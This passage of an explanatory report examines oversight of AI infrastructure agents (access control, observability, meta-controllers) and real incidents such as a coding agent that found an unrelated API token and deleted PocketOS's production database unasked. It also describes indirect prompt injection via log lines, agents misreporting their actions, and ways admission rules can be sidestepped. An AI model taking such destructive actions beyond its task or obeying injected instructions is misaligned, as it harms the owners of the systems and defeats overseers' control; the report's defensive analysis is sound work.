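# Access control, observability and meta-controllers as oversight for autonomous infrastructure agents

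## What are autonomous infrastructure agents, and how can they be overseen?

An autonomous infrastructure agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that chooses and carries out operations on the machines, networks, databases and running programs behind a website or an app. When an alarm goes off because a service is slow or failing, the agent reads measurements and logs, looks for the cause and, if it has permission, changes the live system. On-call engineers have traditionally done this work, with help from scripts that handle common faults.

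Three kinds of oversight, which differ mainly in when they work, can keep such an agent within bounds. Access control limits which operations the agent may perform. Observability, the ability to infer what a system is doing from its metrics, logs and traces, lets people find out what the agent did. A meta-controller supervises other controllers or agents and can allow, limit, pause or reverse their actions.

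### Cloud-native systems and Kubernetes

The owner of a large website typically rents machines from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and splits the site into many small programs, perhaps one for search, one for the basket and one for payment. Each program is packaged with the files it depends on in a container, so that it runs the same way on any machine. Engineers call such systems cloud native. The definition in *Who we are*, from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a nonprofit industry body, lists containers, small separate services and declarative interfaces as typical techniques.

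"Declarative" is the important word for oversight. With a declarative interface, an engineer writes down the state the system should be in, instead of issuing commands one after another, and software brings that state about. Kubernetes, an open-source system hosted by CNCF, does this for containers across a group of machines, called a cluster.

An online shop might run ten identical copies of its checkout service so that the service can handle many customers at once and keep working if a machine fails. An engineer declares the number of copies and the program version in a Kubernetes record called a Deployment. If somebody deletes a copy, a controller replaces it. LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* explains that a controller is a small program that compares what is running with what the Deployment declares and acts on the difference.

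That repeated cycle of measuring, comparing and acting is a control loop. A thermostat is the standard example, and Kubernetes' *Controllers* opens with it. Someone sets a temperature, and the device measures the room and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. Kubernetes runs many such loops continuously, each with one narrow responsibility. A cluster may never reach a stable state, and Kubernetes' designers accept this as long as the controllers keep running and can make useful changes.

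Self-repair protects the checkout service against crashes and broken machines, but not against mistaken instructions, because a control loop enforces whatever state someone has declared. If an engineer or an agent changes the declared number of copies from ten to zero, the same loop that would have replaced a lost copy removes all ten. If somebody deletes the Deployment itself, no declaration remains for any controller to enforce.

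### How a request reaches the API server

Engineers, controllers and agents all read or change the cluster's state by sending requests to one component, the API server. Suppose an agent asks the API server to increase the number of copies of the checkout service from ten to twelve. The Kubernetes documentation divides the handling of this request into stages.

The server first authenticates the request by examining its credential, such as a certificate or a token, and either links the request to a user name or rejects it. It then checks authorization by looking for a policy that lets this user perform this operation on this object. Many clusters express these policies as role-based access control (RBAC) rules, which state which identities may perform which operations on which kinds of object. Because the request is a write action, meaning that it would change something, it then goes through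 admission control, where further modules inspect its content (here, the number twelve) and can alter or reject it. If the modules admit the request, the server checks that the record is well formed and stores it. A controller acts only after the record is stored. It detects that the service is two copies short and requests two more, which other components place on machines and start. An audit log records these steps in chronological order.

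A cluster can have several authorization modules, and a request needs approval from only one of them, but any admission module can reject it. Admission control does not apply to read-only requests, so authorization alone determines which logs and stored passwords a purely diagnostic agent can see through the API server.

Outside Kubernetes, agents work through the cloud provider's interface. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways of using it: a software library, typed commands, files that declare the intended infrastructure, and clicks in a web portal. All four end in calls to the same low-level interface, which makes that interface a natural place for a check. It is separate from the Kubernetes API server, so an agent with credentials for both could shut down the rented machines under the checkout service without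 sending Kubernetes a request.

### Controllers and language-model agents

A conventional controller can take only a few actions. The Horizontal Pod Autoscaler, which CNCF guidance recommends for matching capacity to demand, changes the number of copies of a program according to processor load, memory use or another measure, such as request volume. Engineers can read its code and predict how it will respond to a given set of measurements. Adding copies is the right response when an online shop's checkout is slow because more customers have arrived, but the autoscaler may also add them when the cause is a fault in last night's release, because the number of copies is the only thing it can change.

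Real incidents often fall outside such a repertoire. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson et al., 2026) cites a study in which roughly 60% of severe incidents had causes other than the application's code, including configuration, deployment and dependencies between services. The component that shows the symptom is often not the one at fault, so after detecting an anomaly, human operators narrow down its location, work out the root cause, apply a fix and check that the system has recovered. Fixed scripts can carry out these steps only for conditions their programmers foresaw, while an agent can attempt them for other conditions too.

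An autonomous infrastructure agent works in a loop, which Podala Narasimha (2026) describes in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*. The agent receives a goal. Its language model processes the context, which is the text it currently has as input, and outputs the name of a tool and its arguments, for example "set the number of copies" with the values "checkout" and "12". Software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The loop repeats until the model's output states that the goal has been met.

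An agent resembles a thermostat only in part. Nobody has specified in advance which tool it will use next or with what arguments, so reviewing code cannot establish what it will do. The choice depends on the model, its instructions and everything that has entered the context during the task, including log lines, which an attacker may be able to write. In one of Podala Narasimha's examples, a log line contains an instruction to delete a service, and the agent carries it out with its own credentials. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

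Podala Narasimha concludes that no safeguard should depend on the model behaving well, and that every control must hold even if an attacker has full command of the agent. His paper proposes a design and does not measure attacks, so it cannot show how often an attacker would gain that command. He also lists failures in which a model error or a feedback loop produces harmful actions without an attacker. The same controls would contain these failures, so his conclusion does not depend on attacks alone.

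In practice, one system can combine both sorts of program. The operator that Li and colleagues built runs ordinary code, called detectors, over the state of the cluster, and uses a language model only when a detector finds something wrong. After a repair, the agent writes new detectors and repair instructions as text files that an engineer can read and edit. Across 11 open-source applications, these accumulated files cut the time to resolve recurring faults by 52%. That figure does not measure how much harm a wrong repair might do. As a useful precaution, a separate agent writes the basic health checks, and the agent making the repair cannot redefine them to make a failed repair look like a success. This design gives people some code they can review, but a model wrote it, and a model still investigates any fault that no stored repair fits.

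### What current products do

Commercial agents began mostly with diagnosis, and several have since moved towards action. According to AWS, its DevOps Agent starts an investigation when an alert fires, tests possible causes against logs, metrics and recent code changes, and proposes a mitigation plan. In a demonstration AWS published, the agent took four minutes to trace an alarm about server errors to a database that was refusing writes because of a recent deployment. It recommended either adding database capacity or returning to the earlier code. AWS selected and reported this case itself, so it illustrates what the product is for but provides little evidence of how often the diagnosis is right.

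The agent gained the ability to make changes on 25 August 2026. AWS's *What's new*, a log of product changes, describes "directed actions", which are operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions are available by default, but the customer must enable any that create or modify resources. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the feature within days of its release on two deliberately broken systems. In one, the agent had found the missing firewall rule but could not restore it because that operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. In the other, the agent asked for approval. After Takayama approved the change by pressing a button, the agent added the missing network route and the application recovered. According to AWS documentation that he quotes, the agent also cannot delete resources,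 even with a person's approval. This limit is part of a larger division of permissions.

Other products automate different amounts of incident response. New Relic (2026), a monitoring company, announced that its agents can investigate incidents together with AWS's, which covers only diagnosis. Another arrangement from AWS passes the mitigation plan to a coding agent, which edits the relevant files and submits the edit for review. Once a developer approves it, a conventional deployment system makes the change. *Harness and AWS collaboration accelerates AI-driven autonomous software delivery*, a trade report in DQ Channels, says the software company Harness offers agents that both investigate incidents and apply fixes, though this is the vendor's description rather than a test result.

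Red Hat's *Architecting Cloud-Native Ambient Agents* (2026) goes further still, outlining agents that respond to events continuously without being prompted. Red Hat presents these agents as a direction for development, not a supported product. "Autonomous" can therefore mean quite different things. AWS's agent, for example, investigates without being asked but changes something only when a person asks for the change and then approves it.

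### The checkout example and the three kinds of oversight

In the shop example, the checkout service is running as ten copies and has become slow. The agent assigned to fix it has four possible actions.

- It may add copies. This helps if demand has grown. If all the copies are waiting for the same overloaded database, extra copies send it still more work.
- It may remove copies. This can relieve an overloaded database, but it leaves less capacity for customers, and none at all if the number reaches zero.
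- It may restore the previous version of the program, a rollback. This helps if the latest release caused the slowness, and otherwise discards whatever that release had improved.
- It may delete the service. This cures none of the likely causes, and nobody can pay until someone puts the service back.

The blast radius, the part of the system that one wrong action can damage, differs greatly among the four actions. But the API server receives each one as a write request, and a request to delete is no harder to send than a request to add one copy.

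Access control checks each request before it runs. RBAC can let an agent change the number of copies of a service but not delete the service. Podala Narasimha points out that it cannot allow scaling while forbidding scaling to zero, because RBAC does not check the content of the request. An admission rule can make that distinction, and he provides one that stops agents from deleting services or scaling them to zero. An approval gate, which holds an action until a person permits it, is another form of access control. An action can pass any of these checks and still be wrong. Adding five copies, for example, is an ordinary request, but whether it helps depends on a database that the rule does not check.

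Observability covers what happens during and after the action. The audit log can show when the agent's identity was used to increase the number of copies from ten to fifteen. A trace, which is a linked record of the steps in one task, can connect that change to the alarm that started the investigation, the model's outputs and any approval. Metrics show whether checkout became faster. An engineer can use these records to reconstruct what happened and perhaps correct the agent's instructions. But the records can't stop an action by themselves, so if the agent deletes the service, customers will already be unable to pay by the time an engineer has a complete account of the deletion.

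A meta-controller keeps a history of the agent's actions and intervenes over time. Suppose the agent adds five copies, finds checkout fast again, removes the five to save money, finds checkout slow, and keeps repeating this cycle. Each request is within its permissions, so a check based only on the current request would allow them all. A meta-controller with a record of the last hour could limit the agent to one change every ten minutes, pause it after the third reversal, or return the service to ten copies and call an engineer. Podala Narasimha includes runaway loops of this kind among the threats he lists. He proposes limiting the rate of actions, capping budgets and installing circuit breakers, which halt further action past a set threshold. These are simple meta-controllers. Control theory is needed to work out what a more elaborate one could guarantee.

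Access control, observability and meta-controllers differ in when they act and whether they use the agent's history, so the same piece of software can belong to different categories depending on how it works. An admission module in the API server acts as a meta-controller if it looks up the agent's last twenty requests before ruling on the next one. A person who approves each request without seeing the others is exercising access control, however experienced she is. A meta-controller also relies on observability for its history. If measurements of the checkout service's speed arrive five minutes late, an agent that acts every thirty seconds can make ten changes before the meta-controller receives any data on the effect of the first.

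## What has gone wrong when AI agents changed live systems?

AI agents have done damage to real companies comparable to that in the hypothetical checkout example. The most fully documented public case involves PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the one its customers were using. Developers mostly use Cursor to write code, but it acted as an infrastructure agent when it sent a command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

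### How an agent deleted the PocketOS database

Jer Crane, the founder, published the most detailed account while the data was still missing. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the software where developers try out changes before customers see them.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a key or password did not match the one the system expected.
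3. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set about fixing the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a block of lasting storage that Railway attaches to a running program.
4. It searched for an API token, a credential for sending requests to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services.
5. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's server accepted the token and carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production data, and the backups disappeared with it. Crane put the time at nine seconds.

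Railway confirms the last steps of this sequence. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for the company that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to everything in the account, and that the server ran the deletion immediately. Crane was publicly blaming Railway at the time, so the agreement between the two is good evidence for these points. Crane is the only source for the earlier steps, including the credential mismatch and the search for a token.

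Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the page for creating them did not make the choice clear. Except for a login scheme for third-party apps, the narrower tokens he lists are restricted by workspace, project or environment, not by operation. A token restricted to the staging environment would have prevented this deletion. But PocketOS needed its token to manage web addresses, presumably those of its live services, and a token restricted to production might still have been able to delete the production volume. Crane proposes limiting tokens to particular operations, so that a token for managing web addresses could not delete a volume.

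Railway recovered the data that early reports had treated as lost for good. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported that months of data had gone. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and on the Saturday its customers could not find bookings for people who had come to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced the recovery in a post that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces. Abdelwahab states that PocketOS has all of its data back. He explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. The lasting harm was therefore about three days without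 recent records and a lot of manual work.

### What the agent's "confession" can establish

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. It replied with several paragraphs of apology, which many outlets quoted, including ITPro in *Nine seconds was all it took*. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given.

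The agent's explanation is weak evidence about the cause. A language model produces such an answer like any other output, from its training and the text in its context. By then the context would normally have contained the command, the rules and an angry question, enough for a plausible apology whether or not the apology describes the computation that led to the command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar point, and Futurism warned that Crane's account is not wholly reliable because it leans on the agent's diagnosis of itself.

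Some of the text can be checked against other records. Crane confirms that the rule the agent quoted against destructive commands matches Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's. As quoted, though, the rule covers only destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume through Railway's interface is not a git command, so the agent may have violated the rule's intent but not its wording, which can happen even when a model follows a written rule closely.

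### Which checks failed at PocketOS

Railway's API destroyed volumes without confirmation or delay, and nothing limited the token to the job Crane had created it for. By using the API, the agent avoided a check in Railway's web dashboard, which gave users 48 hours to cancel a deletion. Railway has since extended that delay to API requests. Written rules were also in place, but they were only text in the model's context. According to Crane, Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands, though he does not say whether PocketOS had switched them on.

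The missing delay had already affected another Railway customer on 13 April, eleven days earlier. In the customer's account, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), two volumes attached at the same place were preventing a database from starting. The customer used the same call to delete one of them, but chose the one that held the production data. The post does not mention an AI agent. In a parallel thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

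So a person could make the same mistake with the same call, and Railway's staff knew about the gap before the agent reached it. At PocketOS, the agent supplied both the plan and the credential. Nobody there intended any deletion, unlike the customer on 13 April, who meant to delete a volume but chose the wrong one.

### The disputed interruption at AWS

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in one of AWS's regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI agent was involved, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, a summary of that report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment, and the interruption lasted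 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that these engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally have required.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions). It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro by default asks for authorization before it acts.

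The two accounts agree that one customer-facing service was interrupted in December, that Kiro was in use, and that permissions let one engineer's session do too much. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence but did not deny it. Its rebuttal does not address the central claim of the newspaper's sources, that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon called the interruption "brief" but gave no duration.

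Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree largely because they address different questions, and both accounts could be true. Amazon explains what made the deletion possible, and it is right that a person or script with the same role could also have deleted the environment. The sources described how the agent came to choose deletion. If a competent engineer with that role would almost never have deleted the environment, then the agent's choice mattered, even though a role with the correct permissions would have blocked the deletion.

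Three kinds of evidence would help to settle this.

- A record of the Kiro session would show what the engineer asked for, whether Kiro proposed the deletion, and whether anyone read and approved that step. If the engineer had asked for the deletion, Amazon's explanation would be much stronger.
- The history of the role would show which permissions the engineer was supposed to have, and whether those would have stopped the deletion.
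- A comparison of similar tasks done with and without Kiro would show whether the agent makes such deletions more likely. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

AWS's internal report on the interruption probably covers at least some of this, but AWS never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS outages blamed on AI tools*. The article also mentions a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which did far more damage. That outage began with DynamoDB, a database service, and involved no AI agent.

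The role's permissions were too broad, and no second person had to approve the change. Kiro had a step that requested authorization, so either somebody approved the deletion or somebody had configured Kiro to skip that step. The public record does not show which.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which implies that it was not mandatory for this kind of access before. The Decoder suggests that the new rule fits poorly with the claim of simple user error. But a second reviewer also catches mistakes that people make without AI, so the rule makes sense whether or not the AI was at fault.

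The newspaper's sources also described a second outage, involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon denied that any such event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. Too little is public about it to draw a conclusion.

Approval rules for agents would not cover every way AI can contribute to an outage. In a later post about failures on its shopping site, Amazon wrote that one involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In that case a person made the change, and Amazon conceded that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

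### Two later cases

In July 2026 a developer described on Reddit how Claude Opus 5 had emptied the live database of a personal website within about ten minutes. Antipov (2026) retells the post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands without asking. The agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma makes this comparison using a scratch database, which it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead of a scratch one.

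All 22 tables were reset. Two disappeared because Prisma rebuilt the database from outdated files that did not include them. The developer could restore much of the content from backups and other sources.

The only source for this incident is one anonymous post, but it describes the mechanism specifically enough for anyone to try on a test database. The setup had neither a separate test database nor a read-only login for the live one, and the developer had waived approval in advance. Approval might not have helped much, because the command is named "diff" and appears only to compare things. A filter that searched commands for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have let it through.

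In the other case, it is uncertain whether an agent was responsible. In autumn 2026 a Swedish production company, Mastiff, lost the finished edit of a season of a television show. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the company's server had deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". Its programme director did not entirely rule out that AI played a part, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The backup system's failure is undisputed, so a working backup is the only check known to have been missing. It is unclear from the public accounts whether anyone bypassed or switched off another check.

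### Testing whether the reported cause produces the harm

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to compare 253 reported incidents with the most detailed source available for each, and a person decided the cases that the agents could not settle. They confirmed 168 reports and corrected 76, usually by changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Two reports, including the television case, conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. Most reports therefore described a real event, but about 30% had some detail wrong.

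To test causes, they then built offline copies of 96 of the incidents, each with a control that was identical except that the reported hazard was removed. They ran agents in both and checked the results with ordinary code, because agents sometimes misreport what they have done.

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a production database belonging to a company called SaaStr during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes. According to the report, the cause was a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. In a reconstruction of the incident, running the project's automatic tests wiped the shared database, and current models did this in about half of the sessions. In the control, the tests used a temporary database, and the production data remained intact in all 15 sessions.

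Across all the replications, agents built on five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. Removing the hazard prevented nearly all the harm, which supports Amazon's emphasis on permissions and separation. But most sessions with the hazard still ended without damage, so the agent's actions in a given run also mattered.

A replication shows that the reported cause is enough to produce the harm in a rebuilt setting. It cannot establish what happened inside the original company, because the researchers do not have its logs. The percentages also do not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations in which an agent had reportedly failed.

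Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of the 72 real-world incidents that harmed someone. Typically the agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard. They also tested adding a warning after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence. This reduced harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard made little difference. But someone has to know about a hazard to write such a warning, and Crane says he didn't know that his web-address token could delete a volume.

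### Why collected incidents give no failure rate

Collections of incidents cannot be used to work out how often agents damage live systems. A collection will contain roughly N × p × r reports, where N is the number of tasks agents perform on live systems, p is the share of those tasks that cause damage, and r is the share of damaging cases that become public. All three are unknown. Even if we knew that one damaging case in ten becomes public, a collection of 200 reports could come from 200,000 tasks of which 1% went wrong, or from 20 million tasks of which 0.01% did.

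The incidents that become public are also a skewed sample. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) draws on the two main public repositories of AI incidents, which together hold 3,754 records, including duplicates. Both collect publicly reported cases and link to media coverage. PocketOS became widely known because its founder wrote a long public post and invited reporters to contact him. The Railway customer of 13 April instead asked for help in a support forum. A company that quietly repairs its database may leave no public trace.

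Percentages calculated within a collection of incidents are also hard to interpret, because they depend on where the records come from. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events. In 336 of them a generative AI system itself took an action, and 81 of those, or 24%, caused real harm. The paper cautions against reading this share as a measure of risk. Across the whole catalogue, harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of real attacks and of failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 records from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations. If researchers published more of these, the overall share would fall even if agents in use were becoming more dangerous.

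In the same catalogue, real harm appears in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems and in 8% of those about systems that wait for approval. This difference may be due more to how each record reached the catalogue than to approval preventing harm. The approval group includes only two records of the kinds that usually involve harm, and the rest are mostly demonstrations and disclosed weaknesses.

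Individual entries can also preserve mistakes. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) includes "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), which covers the Kiro case, describes Amazon's denial fairly, but its automatic classification lists AI as the main cause.

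Companies that sell protection against agents also publish counts, which are useful mainly as leads to cases that somebody could check. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. A Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026), commissioned by the security company Zenity, found that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, announced with a comment from the head of a different security vendor, put the figure at 65%. Different samples or questions could explain the gap. Both figures count organisations with at least one incident, so a firm running thousands of agents counts the same as a firm running one.

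Lists of the largest outages have the opposite bias. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents at the big cloud providers mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, which suggests that agents were not a leading cause of the largest failures. But a deletion at a company the size of PocketOS would not make such a list, however common such deletions became.

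## How far can access control limit what an agent does?

The token the agent found at PocketOS and the role Kiro used at AWS both gave access to far more than the task required. The usual remedy is least privilege, the principle that an identity should hold only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. This works well against operations an agent never has a good reason to perform, such as deleting the checkout service, but less well against operations that are appropriate only in some circumstances, as most repairs are.

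### Giving the agent its own identity

Suppose again that an agent asks the API server to raise the number of checkout copies from ten to twelve. The server first links the request to a user name, and its later checks depend on that name. If the agent uses an engineer's login, the server can't apply stricter rules to the agent than to the engineer, and the audit log shows the same name for both. Podala Narasimha therefore gives every agent its own service account, Kubernetes' type of identity for programs. The cluster's operator can then stop the agent by revoking that account, without locking anyone else out.

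His design also uses credentials that expire. Kubernetes can issue a token that works only for a limited time and only with one intended recipient. The large cloud providers let a program with a service account obtain temporary cloud credentials, so nobody has to store a permanent key. Expiry mainly makes forgotten credentials harmless. If the token at PocketOS had expired, the agent could not have used it. Expiry does little to stop an agent from misusing a credential that is still valid, because a deletion like the one at PocketOS takes seconds.

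An operator also has to protect the link between the service account and its cloud permissions. Part of that link can be a note in the account's own record, so an agent with permission to edit the record might give itself wider access to the cloud. Podala Narasimha proposes that the platform team own the link and prevent the agent from changing it.

### Acting on a person's behalf

An agent with its own identity can let people bypass the limits on their own permissions. Suppose a support worker may read the checkout service's logs but not change how many copies of the service run, and the agent may do both. If the agent uses its own permissions no matter who is asking, the worker can make the change by asking the agent. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it.

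Delegated authority closes this gap. If U is the set of operations the user may perform and A is the set the agent may perform, the agent may perform only the operations in both sets, U ∩ A, when acting for that user. The support worker gets only the logs. An engineer who may delete services still can't delete one through the agent, because deletion is not in A.

In Podala Narasimha's design, a gateway (a server between the agent and its tools) exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. The tool then checks the permissions of both. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* describes a similar limit in a commercial data platform. By default, an agent there has all of its user's permissions, which can include writing to production databases. An administrator can limit what agents do for users, but this limit cannot grant privileges the user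 lacks.

Delegation helps only when there is a user and that user's permissions are reasonably narrow. An alarm rather than a user often triggers an infrastructure agent, and then only A limits what it can do. When the user is a senior engineer, U may cover the whole system. If the engineer using Kiro had too broad a role, as Amazon maintains, then passing on that engineer's permissions would have prevented nothing. In a chain of agents, each subtask must also carry the user's identity, and Podala Narasimha lists this among the things that have no standard yet.

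### What RBAC and admission rules can tell apart

After the API server identifies the sender of a request, it checks the RBAC rules. An operator would normally give the agent a role limited to checkout's namespace, a named section of the cluster. Kubernetes treats the number of copies as a separate resource, so the role can let the agent change that number without letting it edit the rest of the Deployment or delete it. But RBAC does not check what number the agent chooses, so the agent could also set it to zero.

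Rollback is harder to confine. To restore the previous version, the agent has to edit the part of the Deployment that specifies which program to run, and RBAC cannot restrict that edit to the previous version. An agent with permission to roll back checkout can therefore replace it with a different program.

The admission rule that Podala Narasimha published in October 2026 does check the number. Besides blocking deletion and scaling to zero, it keeps agents' service accounts from changing anything in the namespaces that run Kubernetes or the agents themselves. Combined with a role that permits scaling and nothing else, the rule gives these results for checkout:

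| Request | RBAC role for scaling only | Admission rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies to twelve | Allows | Allows |
| Ten copies to one | Allows | Allows |
| Ten copies to zero | Allows | Refuses |
| Delete the Deployment | Refuses | Refuses |

A cut from ten copies to one passes both checks. If the copies share the traffic equally, the cut leaves checkout with a tenth of its capacity, which is hardly better than none on a busy day.

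An attacker could use the same gap. In one of Podala Narasimha's examples, a malicious log line contains an instruction to free capacity by scaling checkout to zero, and the gateway and the API server each have a rule that blocks the request. Neither rule would apply if the instruction were to scale checkout to one copy. A separate agent would still read the logs and pass on only a summary, and a person would still have to approve any scaling in production. But the two rules were attractive because they didn't depend on a model's summary or a person's attention, as these other defences do.

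It is easy to write a stricter admission rule that refuses any cut of more than half, because Kubernetes gives such rules both the old and new versions of the record. The agent could still reduce checkout from ten copies to one in four permitted steps, going through five, three and two. To prevent this, the server would need a history of earlier changes, and keeping one is a job for a meta-controller. A fixed minimum of, say, six copies would work without that history, but it would also keep six copies running through quiet nights and prevent the agent from going lower to relieve an overloaded database.

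A less obvious weakness is that the rule applies only when the user name on a request belongs to an account in the agents' namespace. In the same design, agents have no network route to the API server, and tool servers send requests for them using their own accounts. The operator therefore has to extend the rule to those accounts. Podala Narasimha's architecture calls for this, but his sample rule does not include it.

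He also suggests using Kubernetes' impersonation feature for delegated requests, which lets an agent send a request in a user's name. The server then checks the user's RBAC permissions, not the overlap between the user's and the agent's. The request also reaches admission control under the user's name, so a rule written for agents' accounts no longer covers it. The API server would therefore let an agent delete the checkout service if it impersonated an engineer who may delete services. Anyone who uses impersonation alongside such a rule has to write the rule to cover impersonated requests.

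Podala Narasimha reports no measured results. He used his own judgement to decide which controls cover which threats, and he proposes experiments to test those judgements, such as switching off the upper layers to see whether a lower one prevents the harm alone. The sample rule also needs testing, because its condition lets through any request that omits the number of copies. An operator should check how each type of scaling request represents zero before relying on the rule.

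### How AWS DevOps Agent divides its permissions

AWS's DevOps Agent has a more elaborate division of roles. It investigates under a monitoring role and makes changes under another. AWS supplies a ready-made policy for the monitoring role, and its security guidance from June 2026 is to grant only the read permissions that investigations need. The agent gets a read-only view of the cluster on AWS's Kubernetes service, according to AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent*, and the customer can restrict that view to particular namespaces. A separate role governs what people can see and do in the agent's web app.

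To let the agent make changes, the customer creates an additional role. The ready-made policy for this role, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows every operation on every resource, except in nine groups of services that deal with identities, credentials and accounts. It also allows eight harmless operations from those groups, such as listing the available regions. Databases and storage are not among the exclusions, so the policy lets the agent delete them. During the product's preview, AWS had advised customers to name specific actions and avoid wildcards when writing policies for the agent.

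The role is only a ceiling, however. Takayama, quoting AWS's guide, explains how each change gets a narrower set of permissions:

1. The agent proposes a specific operation, and a person approves it.
2. The agent composes a session policy, a temporary set of permissions covering only that operation and the resources it affects. It can include only operations from a list that AWS maintains.
3. The agent receives temporary credentials tied to the session policy. An operation succeeds only if the role's policy and the session policy both allow it.

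An agent can do only what both its role and its session policy allow. This explains Takayama's two results. The agent could add the network route because both allowed it, but it could not restore the firewall rule because only the role allowed that.

Some operations stay out of the agent's reach even when its role permits them and a person approves. The agent may not perform deletions, which AWS leaves to people using their own credentials, or alter permissions boundaries, which cap what a role can be given. It also may not start a machine or program that runs under another role, because it could then act through it with permissions the agent does not hold itself.

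This is a better arrangement than a single standing grant because the approval determines what the credential allows. An agent with permission to add one route cannot use the resulting credential to change a database. However, nearly all of the narrowing happens in AWS's own software, and if that software composed a session policy wrongly, the ready-made role would do little to contain the error. A customer can guard against this by writing a narrower policy for the role, which still applies if the session policy is wrong. But an approved repair will then fail during an incident if the customer forgot to include the operation.

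The safeguards Takayama describes also apply to calls the agent makes to AWS itself. The agent can reach other systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Since May, customers have been able to connect up to 500 such tools to one agent space, the unit in which they configure the agent. These tools can have their own credentials, and AWS makes customers responsible for checking that the tools are read-only. If a customer connects a tool that can write to a deployment system, the agent has a second way to change production, and the AWS role does not control what the deployment system does next.

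The change in August also altered the defence against injected instructions. In June, AWS's security guidance listed a safeguard under which the agent's tools could open tickets and support cases but could not change any other resources. A malicious log line could therefore mislead the agent but could not make it change the infrastructure. Customers who have since enabled changes rely instead on a person to approve a narrowly defined operation, and that person has to notice if the plan rests on a false log line.

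### Separating reading from writing in AOI

Researchers can test whether this sort of separation also makes an agent better or worse at its job. In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an agent system around this separation and ran it on Kubernetes clusters with deliberately introduced faults.

AOI divides the work among four agents. The Observer forms hypotheses and decides what to do next, but never accesses the cluster directly. It can send the Probe to run read-only commands, such as listing programs or fetching logs, or the Executor to make a change. The Executor's commands pass through a filter that recognises 47 permitted patterns. The Compressor condenses the results, and the Observer sees only the condensed version.

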